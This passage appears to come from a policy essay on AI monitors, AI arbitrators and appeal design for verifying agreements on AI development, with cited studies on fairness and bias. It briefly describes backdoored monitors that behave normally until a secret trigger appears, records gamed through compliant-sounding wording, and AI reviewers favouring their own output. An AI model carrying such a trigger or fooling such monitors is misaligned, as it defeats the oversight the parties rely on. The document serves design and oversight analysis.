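| Right to contest | The procedure seemed fairer | 14% |
| Human oversight | No detectable effect on the procedure | Under 1% |

Some participants read that Kim could send new information to the original decision-maker, which in half of these cases was the software alone. Others read that a different person would decide again using the original information. Both options made the procedure seem fairer by a similar amount, but participants still thought Kim had little voice in the process. On average, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without a right to contest, −0.81 with the first kind of appeal and −0.65 with the second.

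The experiment had only about 11 people for each combination of features, and none of them had lost anything. A company facing a shutdown might care much more about who heard its appeal. An earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues found that none of the appeal designs it tested made decisions seem fairer.

None of this shows whether oversight or appeals make decisions more accurate, because the story about Kim had no correct answer. An appeal could make people feel heard but never change a result. A strict audit might prevent many false accusations without making the process seem fairer to the people still accused.

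Two studies also offer some evidence of what people want from an appeal. Yurrita and other researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, and found that they wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it and a clear account of who was responsible. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework, and found that respondents expected the same processes for contesting a machine's decision as for a person's. Most submissions came from academics and the private sector, so they may not reflect the views of people whom algorithms have harmed.

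### The case for a machine that both sides have examined

Human judges also make many mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 2018 study of pretrial release decisions. A model trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, which the study measured mainly by missed court dates. The model was more consistent, while the judges seem to have given too much weight to striking details. An inspector from a rival state might similarly be swayed by a recent news story about the accused.

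Researchers could compare the judges with the model because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. An accusation of secret training may never have such a clear outcome, so an AI judge could be consistently wrong without anyone finding out.

AI could also be more discreet than a human inspector. In one system described in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, two parties jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of one party's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then gives both parties its answers, along with an assessment of whether it had enough access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the auditor's servers delete the data, whereas a human inspector would remember some of it.

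Forethought, a research organisation, also describes an AI arbitrator. The parties agree in advance to use it, and it confirms with them that it has understood their contract. In a dispute, it collects records, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable points of view and explains its decision. The loser can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, pay more to involve human auditors, and finally go to court.

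Advance consent could give a machine's ruling authority. Suppose the United States and China tested an AI arbitrator on hundreds of invented disputes and accepted its answers before either faced an accusation. The losing side would find it hard to call the arbitrator biased. But this consent would mean little to a researcher or a company in Brazil that had no say in choosing the arbitrator.

A treaty dispute would require the AI to interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would obey a government's instructions unless doing so broke a chosen treaty. They could apply the general rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention, or special rules the parties wrote, perhaps with an arbitral body to settle disputes. These agents would restrain their own conduct, which they usually know in advance. An AI that accuses others has a harder task because it has to infer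 what they did.

Forethought admits that a full AI arbitrator would need "a level of fairness and neutrality which isn't attainable today". It also says that AI systems can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about real events. More capable models might weigh evidence better, but their makers could also bias them in subtler ways. Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside an ordinary arbitration, with no power over the outcome. This would be a safe way to find out where the AI and human arbitrators disagree.

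Some parts of the design could hurt an innocent party. The arbitrator would add a small penalty if it judged evidence very likely to be fraudulent. If the cloud company's genuine power log looked forged, the company could lose the case and also incur the penalty for submitting the log. Charging for appeals would also favour governments and large companies over a researcher.

The same technology could help the accused by checking the accuser's claims. Forethought proposes AI that compares an institution's public claims with its internal records, and cites the Post Office's use of Horizon as a scandal that better oversight could have prevented. Such a system might have flagged that the Post Office was defending Horizon in public while its records described faults. The institution would also need a right of reply, and Forethought suggests letting it respond to a mistaken flag by providing more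 data.

### Can a machine measure a promise?

An agreement may contain promises that no instrument can measure the way a power meter measures electricity. Suppose a company promises not to prepare for a forbidden training run, and an AI monitor reads its messages and reports an 87% chance that it broke the promise. That number depends on what counts as preparing and on whether an engineer's message was a plan or a joke. Critics therefore worry that AI monitors will make a disputed interpretation look like a fact. Companies could also use AI to write records that sound compliant, so they might pass the monitor's checks through careful wording instead of good conduct.

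One reply is that human inspectors also interpret evidence, as the American specialists did when they chose which seismic stations to rely on for the Kara Sea tremor. A model's assumptions may be easier to examine than an inspector's, because reviewers can change one word of the rule and run the model again.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects inspectors not to interpret, but it does not give the machine authority to choose between two reasonable readings of a promise. States can give a court that authority by treaty, but a model does not gain it by accurately predicting the court's decisions. The monitor's report could at least separate evidence from interpretation. The company can check a statement such as "Eleven messages discuss a larger training run", but "The company was preparing to break the limit" is an argument, which the company should be able to answer with another reading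 of the same messages.

### A fair hearing under somebody else's rules

A company might receive notice, evidence and a hearing, yet have no chance of winning because its rival wrote the rule. In six of Stewart's cases, people who challenged online platforms obtained full access to the algorithms. They lost all six because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from many claims over what users post.

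Programmers can also change a rule unintentionally when they write a monitor's software. Citron reports that programmers altered more than 900 rules while encoding them in Colorado's benefits system. The system asked whether homeless people applying for food stamps were "beggars", although neither federal nor state policy required the question. The programmers of an AI monitor could likewise decide that bulk tests count as training, without any government having agreed to it.

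Unequal rules can undermine even careful inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, while its other members must give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. India called the treaty discriminatory, an objection that more accurate inspections would not have answered. It refused to join and built its own weapons.

An accuser that has more than one role can still be legitimate. The European Commission has several roles under the AI Act, but an independent court can overturn its decisions. Calo and Citron explain in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that Americans have accepted similarly powerful agencies partly because of their expertise. An agency that could not explain its own monitor's finding would weaken that justification.

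The important safeguard is an outside body that can overturn the finding and, if necessary, the rule. The MIRI draft's Council would have no such body above it, and its first two members could each block a finding against themselves. Anthropic's power to close an account is easier to defend, because a private company can usually choose its customers. That justification doesn't apply if a government imposes sanctions based on Anthropic's logs.

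Good procedure still has some value under an unfair rule. Published reasons can expose the unfairness, and a hearing can clear a company that did not break the rule.

### Would the monitor treat rivals alike?

The United States and China would each suspect the other of biasing a shared monitor. A simple test would submit the same honest workload under each country's name and compare the scores. This would not catch every kind of bias. For example, a monitor trained mostly on Nvidia chips might make more mistakes on Chinese ones, even if nobody intended it to.

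If the monitor falsely flagged 1% of honest American workloads and 2% of honest Chinese ones, testers would need to run it on about 2,300 honest workloads from each country to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The two governments would also have to agree on what equal treatment means. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of violations and falsely flags 1% of compliant workloads in both countries. If 1% of workloads break the rules in one country, 49% of the flags there will be correct. If only 0.1% break them in the other, 9% will be correct. The more law-abiding country could complain that 91% of the accusations against it were false, even though the monitor had the same error rates in both.

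Neither government could do this testing alone, because the other would distrust its choice of cases. Engineers from third countries could run the tests, using cases from both governments. But developers can train a model to behave normally until it sees a secret trigger, and ordinary tests might never include that trigger.

Each government could instead build its own monitor. If a finding required both monitors to agree, each government could protect itself by building one that never flagged its own sites. It would be safer to let a flag from either monitor lead to a request for an explanation, and leave the ruling to people both governments had accepted.

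### When another AI hears the appeal

An appeal to another AI could be quick and cheap, but it would be a weak check if both models made the same mistakes, as models from different companies often do. If one company made both models, it would also have a conflict of interest, because each successful appeal could expose a defect in its own product. AI judges also tend to rate their own output more highly because it is familiar, according to research cited in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

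Chen and colleagues tested five models as reviewers on 19 tasks, in which an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or violated one. They varied how much the assistant wrote about the checks it had supposedly done. The reviewers always had the evidence of each error in front of them, and they caught more than 99% of the errors. But longer accounts made some reviewers reject more of the correct recommendations. One wrongly rejected 58% of them when the assistant gave no account of its checks, and 96% when it gave the most detailed one.

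A company that sent a long, careful defence to a reviewer like that might do worse than one that sent a short denial. The length of the account barely affected the two strongest models, both from Anthropic, so newer models may handle such a defence well. An appeal body would still need to test a model for this before using it.

An appeal can be useless even if its reviewer has a high accuracy score. Suppose 90 of a monitor's 100 findings are correct. An AI reviewer that upheld all 100 would be 90% accurate, but it would not clear any of the ten innocent parties. Testers should measure both how many innocent parties the reviewer clears and how many violators it lets go.

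An AI reviewer would be less dangerous if it could clear the accused or refer the case to human reviewers, but could not confirm a finding itself. Its mistakes would then delay an innocent company's case without condemning the company, though a guilty company might still fool the AI into clearing it.

The people who hear the remaining cases need to be independent of both the accuser and the monitor's maker. In international arbitration, each side often appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to lead the panel. A similar panel could hear disputes over AI development if neither side could dismiss its members or cut their pay for an unwelcome ruling. The panel would also need its own engineers, or it would have to ask the monitor's maker whether the monitor's finding was wrong.
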